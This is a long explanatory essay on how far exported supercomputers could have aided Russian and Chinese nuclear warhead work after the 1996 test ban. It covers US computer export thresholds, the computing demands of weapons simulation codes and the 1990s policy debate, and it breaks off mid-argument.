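# How much supercomputers helped Russia and China with nuclear warheads after the 1996 test ban

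## Warheads, testing and the computer controls of the 1990s

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (the "test ban") opened for signature in September 1996 and forbids all nuclear explosions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China signed it and kept their warheads. Their weapons laboratories then had to study how a warhead would perform without exploding one, and they did this mainly by computer simulation. American companies built most of the world's fastest computers and needed a government licence to sell Russia or China any machine above a set speed. American officials disagreed about how much such machines would help the two countries' weapons programmes. Some thought a powerful enough computer could largely replace a test site, while others thought it would be of little use without the records of past tests and people experienced in using them.

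### What a warhead does, and why designers tested

Most warheads in the large arsenals are thermonuclear, meaning they work in two stages. In the first, conventional explosive squeezes plutonium or uranium until its nuclei split in a runaway chain reaction (fission). The energy from that stage sets off the second, where light nuclei join together (fusion) and the warhead releases most of its energy. Both stages take place within a tiny fraction of a second, at temperatures and pressures that laboratories can reproduce only in part. If the first stage releases too little energy, the second may fail altogether.

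Designers learned a great deal by exploding their devices and measuring the results. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, tests allowed states to prove new designs and build increasingly sophisticated ones. The association, a Washington group that supports arms control treaties, classes the overwhelming majority of tests as "weapons development" or "weapons effects", which means studies of what an explosion does to its surroundings. Checks on old warheads can therefore only have been a small share. When the weapons states gave up testing in the 1990s, they mostly lost a way to develop new weapons.

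### New designs, modified designs and old warheads

It matters a good deal what a laboratory wants its computer for, and the debate of the 1990s often ran three different jobs together.

Designing a new warhead means predicting how an untested device will behave. The difficulty depends on how advanced the design is. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) reminded Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that people designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules. A compact thermonuclear warhead, light enough for one missile to carry several, leaves much less room for error.

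Engineers who modify a tested warhead start from a known result. They might substitute a safer explosive or fit the device to a different missile, and they then have to judge whether the altered version still behaves like the tested one. The more the design departs from the original, the less they can rely on the old test.

An ageing warhead changes even though nobody intends it to. Its radioactive material decays and its explosives deteriorate. When a factory closes, replacement parts may be made by a different process. Engineers have to find these changes and decide whether they matter. The United States has done this since 1993 under a programme called stockpile stewardship, which combines inspection, experiments and simulation.

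The same computer can do all of this work. In 1996 Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy wanted American machines for its weapons laboratories. Russian officials argued that they needed them to keep the stockpile safe and reliable under the test ban, while American critics feared new and improved designs, according to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998). Both sides could have been right, and an inspection would not have settled the matter. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out in *Export Controls* (1998) that visits to exported computers confirmed where a machine was but gave no information on how its owner used it.

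The stakes for the United States also differed. Russia would pose roughly the same threat as before if it kept its old warheads working, whereas China might put more warheads on each missile if it made them lighter. A claim that computers helped a weapons programme therefore means little unless it specifies the task they helped with.

### Who had tested, and how much

The five powers entered the test ban with very unequal testing experience. The counts below come from the same tally, and the dates come from the Arms Control Association's country-by-country list.

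| Country | Explosive tests | Of these, underground | First test | Last declared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 815 | July 1945 | 23 September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 496 | August 1949 | 24 October 1990 |
| France | 210 | 160 | February 1960 | 27 January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | 24 | October 1952 | 26 November 1991 |
| China | 45 | 22 | October 1964 | 29 July 1996 |

Russia has declared no nuclear tests as an independent state; the tests in its record were Soviet. China conducted its last test eight weeks before the test ban treaty opened for signature. India, Pakistan and North Korea have conducted another 11 tests between them, most after 1996.

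Counts of nuclear tests vary slightly depending on what is included. The US government counts 1,054 of its own, including joint tests with Britain. The totals also include 27 American and 116 Soviet explosions that NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, lists as "peaceful nuclear explosions". The last US test, named Divider, was supposed to be followed by a nine-month pause. Hruby (2022), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby commemorates the 30th anniversary of the Divider*, recalled that few people at the time expected the pause to last.

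Even without those 116, the Soviet Union tested about 13 times as often as China. Britain tested no more than China did, but it had American partners and an American test site. The gap between the Soviet and Chinese totals matters because designers check their computer programs against measurements from past explosions, known as test data. In 1996 Russia's laboratories had a large store of this data, much larger than China's.

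### What the treaty forbids, and where it stands

A 1963 treaty had left underground nuclear tests legal. The 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the association's director, said the five powers all take this to rule out any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction.

Under that reading, laboratories may still run subcritical experiments, in which they shock nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining reaction. The Congressional Research Service (2020) confirms that neither the treaty nor the American moratorium prohibits them, and the United States conducts them in Nevada. The treaty does not restrict computer simulation either, so a state can comply fully and still use both methods to study its warheads.

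The treaty has never entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia, the ninth, ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Moscow said it wanted to "mirror" the position of the United States, whose Senate had refused consent to ratification in 1999. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia, as a signatory, is still obliged not to act against the treaty's object and purpose. By October 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it.

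No state openly violates the ban, but the United States now accuses both Russia and China of secret tests at very low yield, which both deny. In early 2026 it alleged one specific case, a Chinese explosion at the Lop Nur site in June 2020, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". Kimball calls the available monitoring data on the 2020 event inconclusive. He also concedes that very small explosions could escape detection, and nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. If either country did run small secret tests, its designers had new measurements after 1996, and one could not credit simulation alone with whatever they achieved.

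### MTOPS, the yardstick for computers

In the 1990s, US officials used the term "high-performance computers" (HPCs) for supercomputers and the most powerful workstations and servers. From 1991, the Commerce Department rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to decide which ones needed an export licence. A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS could in theory complete two billion operations per second.

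The rating gives a machine's theoretical speed, which may be quite different from its speed on a real problem. A group of government, industry and academic specialists who reviewed the measure in December 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000).

In October 1999, a Russian or Chinese military buyer needed an American licence for any computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more, a level that some ordinary desktops already exceeded. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists manufacturers' estimates for three chips on sale that month: 1,710 MTOPS for a fast Intel Pentium III, 2,130 for a rival from AMD and 2,469 for the Motorola G4, used in Apple's new desktop machine. All three were faster than the 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer that American engineers had used to design the F-22, then the country's most advanced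 fighter. By 2004 most new desktops ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

### The licensing thresholds, 1992 to 2006

In 1992 the Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one capable of at least 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Clinton administration, which had promised the computer industry relief, raised the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS in the autumn of 1993, then lowered it to 1,500 within months. Johnston attributes the reduction to lobbying by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. McLoughlin and Fergusson point instead to Japan, the other large maker of supercomputers, which objected that Washington had acted alone and was willing to go only to 1,500.

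In January 1996 the administration made a larger change, sorting countries into four tiers. Allies in tier 1 needed no licences, while states such as Iran and North Korea in tier 4 could buy practically nothing. Tier 3 held about 50 countries, among them Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. Military users and weapons programmes in these countries needed a licence for computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more, while civilian buyers needed one only above 7,000 MTOPS.

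Between the two figures, whether a computer needed a licence depended on who the customer was, which exporters had to find out for themselves under the new rules. This was difficult, particularly in China, where civilian and military institutions were hard to tell apart. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

In 1997 it emerged that American high-performance computers had reached nuclear weapons laboratories in Russia and a military research institute in China without licences. These discoveries turned a dispute about trade rules into an urgent question about how the computers could help develop nuclear warheads.

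Congress responded that November by requiring exporters to give notice of every sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country and giving federal agencies ten days to object. It also required the president to justify any further increase in the thresholds, but they continued to rise, and faster than before.

| Date of decision | Level at which US exporters needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
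| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | Tier 3: 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| July 1999 | Tier 3: 6,500 MTOPS for military users (from early 2000), 12,300 for civilians |
| August 2000 | Tier 3: 28,000 MTOPS for all users |
| January 2001 | Tier 3: 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | Tier 3: 0.75 weighted teraflops, under a new formula |

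The control limit rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS in ten years, nearly a thousandfold increase. The 2006 formula, called Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives extra weight to vector supercomputers, which perform one operation on a whole list of numbers at once. It does not convert neatly into MTOPS, but it loosened the controls again. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), all but one of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for tier 3 since the 2002 change fell below the new limit.

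In July 1999 the White House told Congress that it was raising the limits because faster machines had become too common to control. It could not identify any speed below which a computer had no significant military use, so the limits were not official estimates of how much computing a weapons designer needs. They were shaky even as a guide to what was on the market. The January 2002 rise rested on a forecast that ten companies would soon be selling servers of about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO asked the companies that spring for its report *Export Controls* (2002) and found only one that was selling them.

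The 1996 limits had no firmer basis. The administration relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that machines of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS could already not be controlled. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had still chosen a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had already gathered information on how other countries could use HPCs to design nuclear weapons and to improve advanced ones without testing, but the Commerce Department said the officials who set the thresholds did not use it.

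## How a weapons code uses computing power

A weapons code is a computer program that calculates how a nuclear device changes from the moment its explosive detonates until it has released its energy. A faster computer helps when the programmers know the equations but lack the speed to solve them in enough detail. It does not correct errors caused by a poor understanding of the physics. Weapons laboratories are limited by both computing speed and gaps in their understanding of the physics.

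### Cells and time steps

Because no computer can follow every atom in a warhead, the code divides the object into small volumes called cells and stores a few numbers for each, such as density, temperature and velocity. It then moves forward in small steps of time. At each step it calculates how neighbouring cells push on one another, how much material and heat pass between them, and how much energy the nuclear reactions release. The result is the starting point for the next step.

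*Requirements for ASCI* (Schwitters, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2003) describes codes with up to billions of such points. It was written for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. ASCI, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, was the simulation part of American stockpile stewardship.

Solid metal flows much like a liquid under the pressures inside an exploding warhead, so the code models it with the equations of fluid motion. The simplest codes assume a perfect sphere and need only one line of cells from the centre to the surface. Schwitters and colleagues say these one-dimensional codes get the timing and densities reasonably right but cannot represent swirling flows. A two-dimensional code assumes the object is symmetrical about an axis, like a bottle. A three-dimensional code does not make this assumption.

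Engineering features make real warheads slightly asymmetrical, and instabilities in the flow can add to the asymmetry, according to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023). Age makes warheads less symmetrical still, since cracks and corrosion seldom run evenly around an axis. Maintaining an old warhead can therefore take more computing than designing it did.

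### Neutrons and radiation

Simulating fluid motion takes relatively little computing power. The code also has to track the neutrons that fly from cell to cell and keep the chain reaction going. For every cell, it sorts the neutrons by direction and energy, because a fast one heading outwards behaves differently from a slow one heading in. The National Academies count six dimensions in this calculation, three for position and three for direction and energy, plus time. The X-rays that carry energy from a warhead's first stage to its second need similar treatment.

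*Nuclear Weapons Design Codes*, by the Los Alamos scientists Chandler and Berry (2004), gives rough figures for how much more computing a code needs when it tracks neutrons as well as fluid motion. A detailed three-dimensional calculation of fluid motion might use 1,000 cells in each direction and 10,000 time steps, which makes a billion cells and 10 trillion values to compute. Sorting neutrons into 100 energy groups and 100 directions multiplies that total by 10,000, to 10<sup>17</sup>. Programmers had always cut the number of cells until the problem fitted their computer.

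These processes also affect one another. Fission heats the material, the hot material expands, and the expansion makes neutrons less likely to split another nucleus. The code therefore has to update all the processes together as the calculation advances.

The Monte Carlo method is another way to handle neutrons. The computer follows a large sample of individual particles and draws random numbers to decide where each one collides and what happens next. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1991), in *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, treats this and the calculation on a grid of cells as different computing problems. Grid calculations repeat the same arithmetic over long lists of numbers, which suited the vector supercomputers of the 1970s and 1980s. Monte Carlo programs branch constantly because every particle has its own history, and programmers found them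 hard to adapt to those machines, so a computer that was excellent for grid calculations could be mediocre for Monte Carlo.

### Why finer detail costs so much

If a designer halves the width of every cell, each old cell becomes four in two dimensions or eight in three. The code must also take twice as many time steps, each half as long. This is because a typical code calculates a cell's next state from its near neighbours, so it cannot track a shock wave that crosses more than about one cell per step.

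- In two dimensions the work grows by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 times.
- In three dimensions it grows by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 times.

The computing work generally rises as the third power of the resolution in a two-dimensional simulation and as the fourth power in a three-dimensional one. Schwitters and colleagues use the same fourth-power rule for the ASCI codes.

The rule also means that a large increase in speed produces a much smaller increase in detail. Between 1992 and 2002 the American export limit rose nearly a thousandfold. If the running time stays the same, a thousandfold gain in speed makes the cells ten times narrower in a two-dimensional calculation and less than six times narrower in a three-dimensional one. If export controls left a laboratory with a computer ten times slower than its rival's, it could still run the same three-dimensional problem in the same time with cells 1.8 times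 as wide.

Moving from two dimensions to three increases the computing work much more. If a flat grid has 1,000 cells on each side, adding a third dimension of the same size multiplies the work by 1,000 without improving the resolution.

To check whether their cells are small enough, designers usually run the problem again with finer cells and see whether the answer changes. In three dimensions, they can refine the grid only slightly before they reach the computer's limits. Schwitters and colleagues concluded that the laboratories would always need at least one computer more powerful than those they used for everyday work, just to check the results of that work.

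### Fifty years of machines at Los Alamos

During the Second World War, scientists' wives, members of the Women's Army Corps and local civilians did many of the bomb calculations on mechanical desk calculators, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Chandler and Berry say the first true design code ran in 1951 on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. The codes grew on later machines, for which they give round figures.

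| Period | Machine | Cells | Time steps | Cells × steps | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | ENIAC | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 6 months |
| 1960s | IBM 709, 7090 and Stretch | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | tens of hours |
| 1968 | CDC 6600 | 600 | 10,000 | 6 million | hundreds of hours |
| Early 1970s | CDC 7600 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million | tens of hours |
| Mid-1970s | Cray-1 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 billion | tens of hours |
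| Late 1980s | Cray X-MP and Y-MP | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 billion | tens of hours |
| Late 1990s | ASCI Blue | 1 million | 10,000 | 10 billion | hundreds of hours |
| Early 2000s | ASCI Q | 100 million | 10,000 | 1 trillion | hundreds of hours |

The fifth column simply multiplies the two before it. The totals printed in the talk are up to ten times higher for some machines.

The number of cells rose a thousandfold from the Cray-1 to ASCI Q, but resolution along each dimension may have improved only slightly. A square, two-dimensional grid of 100,000 cells has about 316 cells on each side, while a cube of 100 million has about 464. Real grids are less regular than this, but most of the added cells evidently went into the third dimension. That would also explain why the number of time steps hardly changed.

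The table leaves out how much work the computer does inside each cell. MacKenzie's interviewees at the Livermore weapons laboratory put this at about 200 operations per time step in the early 1960s and 20,000 in the code they were using around 1990. By then, codes included much more physics. The University of Aizu's *LA, LLNL, and Supercomputing* quotes the passage with these figures.

These figures give a rough estimate of the computing power American designers used in their last years of testing. A billion cell-steps at 20,000 operations each makes 20 trillion operations, or about 110 million a second over a 50-hour run. The Pentium III desktop of 1999 was rated at about fifteen times that speed, although it would have reached only part of its rating on such a problem. The United States stopped testing in 1992, before its laboratories had the machines for routine three-dimensional calculations,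 so it had developed its whole arsenal with fairly modest computers and nuclear tests.

Computing power has continued to grow. In June 2026 the El Capitan computer at Livermore ran a standard benchmark at 1.809 exaflops, or 1.8 billion billion arithmetic operations a second, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). This is about 90,000 times the peak speed of ASCI Q, which would allow cells about 17 times narrower under the fourth-power rule. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) announced that Los Alamos is to get two new machines, Mission and Vision, built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise around Nvidia processors.

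### One huge run or a thousand smaller ones

Designers learn by changing one thing at a time and comparing the results, so each run answers only one question. Chandler and Berry estimated that a design study could easily need a thousand runs. They wanted most answers within a week, which meant about 50 hours of machine time per run. At that rate, a thousand runs done one after another would take nearly six years.

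Laboratories distinguish between capability, the most computing power they can apply to one job, and capacity, the total they have for all jobs. In 2003 the American laboratories were shorter of capacity than of capability, and demand for it was about twice the supply. Schwitters and colleagues doubted that runs lasting months added much to a designer's understanding, which develops through long series of similar calculations.

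The largest runs are also difficult to carry out. Chandler and Berry said that a "hero" run typically followed months of debugging and trial runs. Machines like ASCI Q were interrupted about every six hours, so the code had to keep saving its state to be able to restart. Twenty years later, the National Academies reported that routine one-dimensional runs took minutes to hours and two-dimensional ones up to a week, while one of the largest three-dimensional runs occupied 2,400 linked computers for six months. Even in the larger Los Alamos runs, scientists had to simplify the physics more than they wanted.

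An export limit on the speed of each machine restricts capability much more than capacity, because a laboratory can buy several smaller computers and give each a different run. A roomful of permitted machines may handle a thousand separate two-dimensional calculations as well as a single machine that exceeds the limit.

### Peak speed and delivered speed

Manufacturers quote a computer's peak speed, which assumes that its arithmetic units are busy in every clock cycle. Schwitters and colleagues found that the ASCI weapons codes reached only about 0.5 to 15 per cent of peak, depending on the method of calculation and how the programmers had coded it. At those rates, ASCI Q, with a peak of 20 trillion operations a second, would have delivered between 0.1 and 3 trillion.

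The main cause is slow memory. A processor of that period waited around 150 clock cycles for a number from main memory, and two of the Los Alamos codes accessed memory about three times for every arithmetic operation. Chip designers reduce the delay with caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used numbers, but these help only if the program soon needs the same numbers again. The gap between processor and memory speeds had been widening for twenty years, as processors became about 60 per cent faster each year and memory only 7 per cent.

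A high place in the world rankings was therefore a poor guide to a machine's value for weapons work. Japan's Earth Simulator, a vector supercomputer, ranked first in 2003. A Los Alamos team estimated that a machine of the ASCI Q type with a peak of 18 trillion operations a second would match it on a typical mix of ASCI work. ASCI Q already had a higher peak than that. Vector machines can sustain about half their peak on programs that suit them, but the team expected its two codes to reach 5 per cent at most on the Earth Simulator, and one of them did not use the vector hardware at all.

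The gap is just as wide today. China's LineShine, which ranked first in June 2026, reached 2.198 exaflops on the main ranking test, about 80 per cent of its peak, according to TOP500 (2026). That test reuses each number many times after fetching it from memory. On a second test, which depends much more on memory, LineShine reached 22 petaflops (0.022 exaflops), or 0.8 per cent of its peak, and El Capitan reached 17.4 petaflops, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

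A weapons code could therefore run anywhere from 7 to 200 times slower than a computer's peak speed, a much larger gap than the factor of two that the 1997 review of MTOPS had found. Two computers with the same MTOPS rating could differ greatly in their usefulness to a weapons laboratory.

### What speed cannot supply

Even on a computer that delivered its full speed, a weapons code would need accurate physics, such as how the density of plutonium changes with pressure and temperature. In 2003, Schwitters and colleagues wrote that scientists did not know this accurately and had no clear path to finding out. Metals are also made of tiny crystals, which affect how a shock travels. Simulating a shock through every crystal in a fist-sized piece of metal would take about 10<sup>15</sup> cells, ten million times as many as ASCI Q could handle. It would also require data on how the crystals lay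 in that particular piece, which nobody has.

Turbulence and mixing are hard to simulate for a similar reason. A turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes, and the small ones help determine how two materials mix. The work of calculating them all grows as the cube of the Reynolds number, a standard measure of how turbulent a flow is, so doubling that number multiplies the work by eight. The JASON team estimated that simulating a single cube of fluid in which turbulent mixing is just fully developed requires about five billion cells, fifty times the number in ASCI Q's largest runs.

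Some of these problems remain unsolved after several generations of computers. The National Academies judged in 2023 that even an exascale computer could not predict from basic physics how a solid explosive detonates. This detonation is the first stage of a warhead's operation, and small errors in predicting it grow with each later stage.

A new computer also needs a weapons code, which can take years to write. *Computational Science Demands a New Paradigm* (Post and Votta, 2005), drawing on a study of six ASCI code projects, found that a team of 15 to 30 people needed about eight years to write a three-dimensional weapons simulation for the new machines. Two of the six projects failed, even though the laboratories had decades of experience. Scientific programs also tend to contain about seven faults per thousand lines. At that rate, an ASCI code of half a million to a million lines would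 have 3,500 to 7,000 faults.

### Calibration against past tests

Where the physics is uncertain, programmers use simplified formulas with adjustable quantities called knobs. They simulate a device that their country has already exploded and adjust the knobs until the result matches the measurements. American designers relied on this process, called calibration, throughout the testing years, and it worked well.

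However, a code can match a test even when its physics is wrong, because errors can cancel. For example, a code might overstate one loss of energy by 10 units, understate another by 10, and still reproduce the test perfectly. In a modified device where the first loss is a tenth larger, the code would overstate that loss by 11 units, and the total would be wrong by 1. If the first loss doubled, the total would be wrong by 10. These numbers are invented, but this kind of cancellation is why a calibrated code is fairly reliable close to a tested design and less reliable further away.

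A warhead can also fail abruptly if the output of its first stage drops below what the second stage needs. The National Academies call this threshold a performance cliff and say that scientists do not know exactly where such cliffs lie. A small error in the calculation matters much more near a cliff than far from it. The National Academies judge that the old calibrated codes are "not predictive outside the range of the data".

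A larger collection of tests widens that range. It also makes errors less likely to cancel by luck, because one setting of the knobs has to reproduce many different explosions. Schwitters and colleagues warned that if every test needs its own setting, the code has no real predictive power for a device unlike any of them. Russia started from a far better position than China because it had many more tests to check its codes against.

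Developers check whether a code can be trusted by comparing its results with measurements, which is called validation. Post and Votta argue that a code is valid only for particular kinds of problem, and that the best check is to predict an experiment's result before anyone carries it out. Matching a known result is weaker evidence, because programmers may have tuned the code to fit it. The test ban ruled out the best check for a complete warhead. Laboratories can still predict the results of smaller experiments, and they can check the code against some old tests that they did not use to calibrate it.

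A calibrated code works well for an ageing warhead while the changes are small, but a new design may fall entirely outside the data used to calibrate the code. New designs also have the greatest need for extra computing power, because the designer has to replace adjustable parameters with detailed physics.

Faster machines make some of that possible, and the ASCI codes had fewer adjustable parameters than the older ones. But better physics can achieve the same with less computing. Omar Hurricane, a physicist at Livermore, studied a problem in how materials fail, which designers had long handled with an adjustable fix. He tried a simple model from 1947, devised to explain why welded wartime ships had cracked in icy seas. It ran orders of magnitude faster than the detailed alternative. Schwitters and colleagues thought it might make the old fix largely unnecessary, because it agreed well with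 data from past nuclear tests.

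## The case that computers could replace tests

The Americans who pressed for tight export controls in the 1990s believed that fast computers would let Russia and China regain much of what they had lost under the test ban. The best known were John Glenn, a Democratic senator from Ohio; Gary Milhollin, a law professor who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group in Washington; and Stephen Bryen, who oversaw technology controls at the Pentagon from 1981 to 1988. In 1999 a select committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by the California Republican Christopher Cox, made the same argument in a report on China.

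None of them set the argument out formally, but it rests on four premises:

- Without explosive tests, simulation is the main way left to learn how a changed warhead will behave.
- Faster machines let designers make more runs, vary more quantities and use finer models.
- A country that has tested little gains the most, because it has the most left to find out.
- The United States, with more tests behind it than anyone, was itself spending heavily on simulation.

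If all four hold, an American company that sells a fast computer to a Chinese institute may be helping China build lighter warheads without breaking the test ban.

In 1989, seven years before the test ban, Glenn warned that states could acquire an arsenal "without having to take the step of actually exploding, or even assembling" a device. Johnston reads this as a reference to tests on a computer, but the words he quotes do not mention computers and could equally describe a state that trusted an untested bomb. Glenn's position on computers was plain by July 1997, when he backed an amendment by Thad Cochran, a Mississippi Republican, that would have required the government to approve every sale of a machine between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Cochran argued that American exports were letting Russia and China simulate tests that they could not otherwise run, according to the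 debate in the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997).

### Simulation in place of tests

The Wisconsin Project argued in *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs* that supercomputers can help "maintain, refine, and develop" nuclear weapons without testing because they can simulate the conditions inside an exploding warhead. Milhollin had given the reasoning some years earlier in the Wisconsin Academy Review's *Designing the Third World Bomb* (1990), which opposed selling supercomputers to Brazil, Israel and India.

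People who favoured those sales pointed out that the first bombs came before supercomputers. Milhollin replied that the early designers had made up for slow arithmetic with tests. The Energy Department estimated that designers needed about 180 physical tests for the high-explosive part of a 1955 weapon, and that computation had since cut the number to fewer than five. The department had also run the Manhattan Project's design on a Cray supercomputer, which correctly calculated its yield in twenty minutes. In the 1940s nobody could determine the yield without a test, and a team with the calculators of the time would have needed 6,000 years to do the same calculation.

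These figures are impressive, but they prove less than Milhollin wanted. The 180 tests concerned the conventional explosive, and most were almost certainly not nuclear, since the United States has carried out only 1,030 nuclear tests for all its warhead types combined. The test ban allows experiments with conventional explosive, so the computers reduced the need for tests that Russia and China could still carry out. The Cray did reproduce a nuclear measurement, but the department already knew the answer, and by 1990 American programmers had 45 years of test data for calibrating their codes. A laboratory without those data might have got a wrong answer from the same Cray.

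In Milhollin's account, American designers also used tests. They simulated a proposed warhead on a computer, exploded it underground and then fed the measurements back into the code. Under a test ban, designers can't correct the code with measurements from new explosions.

Weapons designers still have to rely more on simulation when they can no longer conduct nuclear tests. Harold Johnson of the GAO told Congress in April 1997 that the United States now relied on a combination of data from past tests, non-nuclear experiments and computer simulation. This only partly supports the first premise, because simulation was one of three substitutes. However, it was the one for which a foreign laboratory could buy the equipment from American companies.

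Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, seemed to confirm the critics' fears. In January 1997 he announced that his ministry had acquired American supercomputers for simulating nuclear explosions (Diamond 1997, *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*). According to Milhollin (1997), in *Testimony*, Mikhailov also told the press that Russia was still designing new weapons and would now do it with simulated explosions. Johnson repeated the ministry's milder explanation, that it was maintaining old warheads. Mikhailov publicised the purchases deliberately, so his boasts are weak evidence of what the machines could do.

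Both sides accepted that a country could build a bomb without a fast computer. Milhollin conceded this for a state's first atomic weapon. The Cox Committee went further and called fast machines "not necessary to design nuclear warheads", though it added that designers could use them. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told senators that building a nuclear weapon took no sophisticated computers, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls* (1997). Reinsch was right, but Milhollin was worried about better warheads that needed fewer tests.

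### More runs and finer models

The Cox Committee considered faster machines valuable because they allow more runs, more physics in the code and simulations in three dimensions instead of two. The benefit of a new machine depends on what the laboratory already had, and this was hard to establish even for a known sale. In 1996 Silicon Graphics, a Californian manufacturer, sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's weapons design laboratories. Mikhailov said they increased his designers' computing power tenfold. The Energy Department gave Congress a lower estimate, but Milhollin objected that it assumed the Russians could link nearly every Pentium computer on the site using the most advanced software available. He said other experts in the department had estimated increases of thirtyfold to a hundredfold. He also accused the department of a conflict of interest, because Silicon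 Graphics supplied computers for the department's own stockpile work.

Even at the highest of these estimates, the calculations would not have become dramatically more detailed. With a hundred times the speed, a designer can make the cells about three times narrower in a three-dimensional calculation and four to five times narrower in a two-dimensional one. The designer can instead do a hundred times as many runs in the same time, so a study of a thousand runs that would have taken nearly six years would take three weeks.

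This is the strongest part of the case that computers are valuable, but it weakens the case for export controls, since a laboratory can spread separate runs over several permitted machines. Bryen instead told Congress in October 1999 that the machines to worry about had tens or hundreds of processors working in parallel, closely tied to their memory, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000). He considered MTOPS a poor way to identify them and proposed lifting controls on every computer with fewer than eight processors. His rule would mainly have hindered laboratories that wanted to do one very large calculation.

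The machines in dispute were too slow for the very large calculations, by the Cox Committee's own figures. The committee judged that complete three-dimensional models, which it called critical for assessing major warhead changes without tests, required a million MTOPS or more. The most powerful American computers China had received were rated at about 10,000. At a hundredth of the speed, a four-day calculation takes more than a year, assuming it fits in the memory.

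The committee's case against the exported machines therefore depended on two-dimensional work. It thought computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS were useful for estimating the effect of smaller changes but admitted that their precise value was unclear. Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican who opposed Cochran's amendment, told the U.S. Senate that the machines sought for weapons design started at 20,000 MTOPS. The committee also printed an Energy Department table of computing requirements, but its range was so wide that the committee could not tell where China's needs fell.

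### Why China stood to gain most

China had tested little and wanted smaller, lighter warheads. The Cox Committee reasoned that a country with fewer tests has more gaps in its understanding for computers to explore. It cited the Energy Department's judgement that China, if it obeyed the test ban, would need high-performance computers for its weapons programme more than any other nation.

Milhollin emphasized a study that the department had completed in June 1998. In the Washington Post's *Helping Others Build the Bomb* (1998), he wrote that China, India and Pakistan would need computers of about 4,000 MTOPS to improve their bomb designs, and that the department expected the greatest effect in China. A year later, citing a recent report by the department, he told the House Armed Services Committee that such machines "would directly aid" the three countries' design work. The difference matters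 because a lower export limit might have stopped China from improving its designs if it needed these machines, but could only have slowed it down if they merely helped.

China may have had the greatest need for computers without being able to get the greatest benefit from them. Its short test record gave it more questions to put to a computer but less data for checking the answers. The Cox Committee wrote that the usefulness of modelling depended on test data and programmers' skill as well as computing power, but it tended to treat need and benefit as the same.

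### Stolen designs

The committee believed that China had stolen design information on American warheads, including the W-70, a neutron bomb, and the W-88, a thermonuclear warhead for submarine-launched missiles. China denied this. The committee's most specific fear was that computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might be powerful enough to help China use the information without further explosive tests.

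A country that steals a thoroughly tested design may never have checked its own codes against a test of such a device. If Chinese designers had only the American information, they would have been simulating a device outside their own experience, where a calibrated code is least reliable. They would have been much better placed if they had exploded a similar device before China stopped testing, because they would have had a measured result to start from. The remaining work would have been to turn that device into a warhead that fitted a missile. The committee thought that two-dimensional modelling might be enough for this and that machines of as little as 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS would help.

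This is the most plausible way the exported computers could have mattered. It is much narrower than replacing a test site, because it starts with a successful test.

The committee also judged that China would need far less computing power if it obtained American test data and the codes that went with them. This was a good reason to guard the records at Los Alamos and Livermore. It also weakens the argument about exports, because it implies that a laboratory with the right data can manage with a slow machine.

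### Did American spending show need?

The United States had made a policy of replacing tests with computers. ASCI's stated vision, quoted on a slide in the HDF Group's *ASCI Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative*, was to move promptly from "nuclear test-based methods to computational-based methods" of ensuring that the stockpile was safe, reliable and performed as required. One could infer that the United States, which had conducted the most tests, would not pay for this unless the computers were valuable, and that China, with fewer tests, would want them even more.

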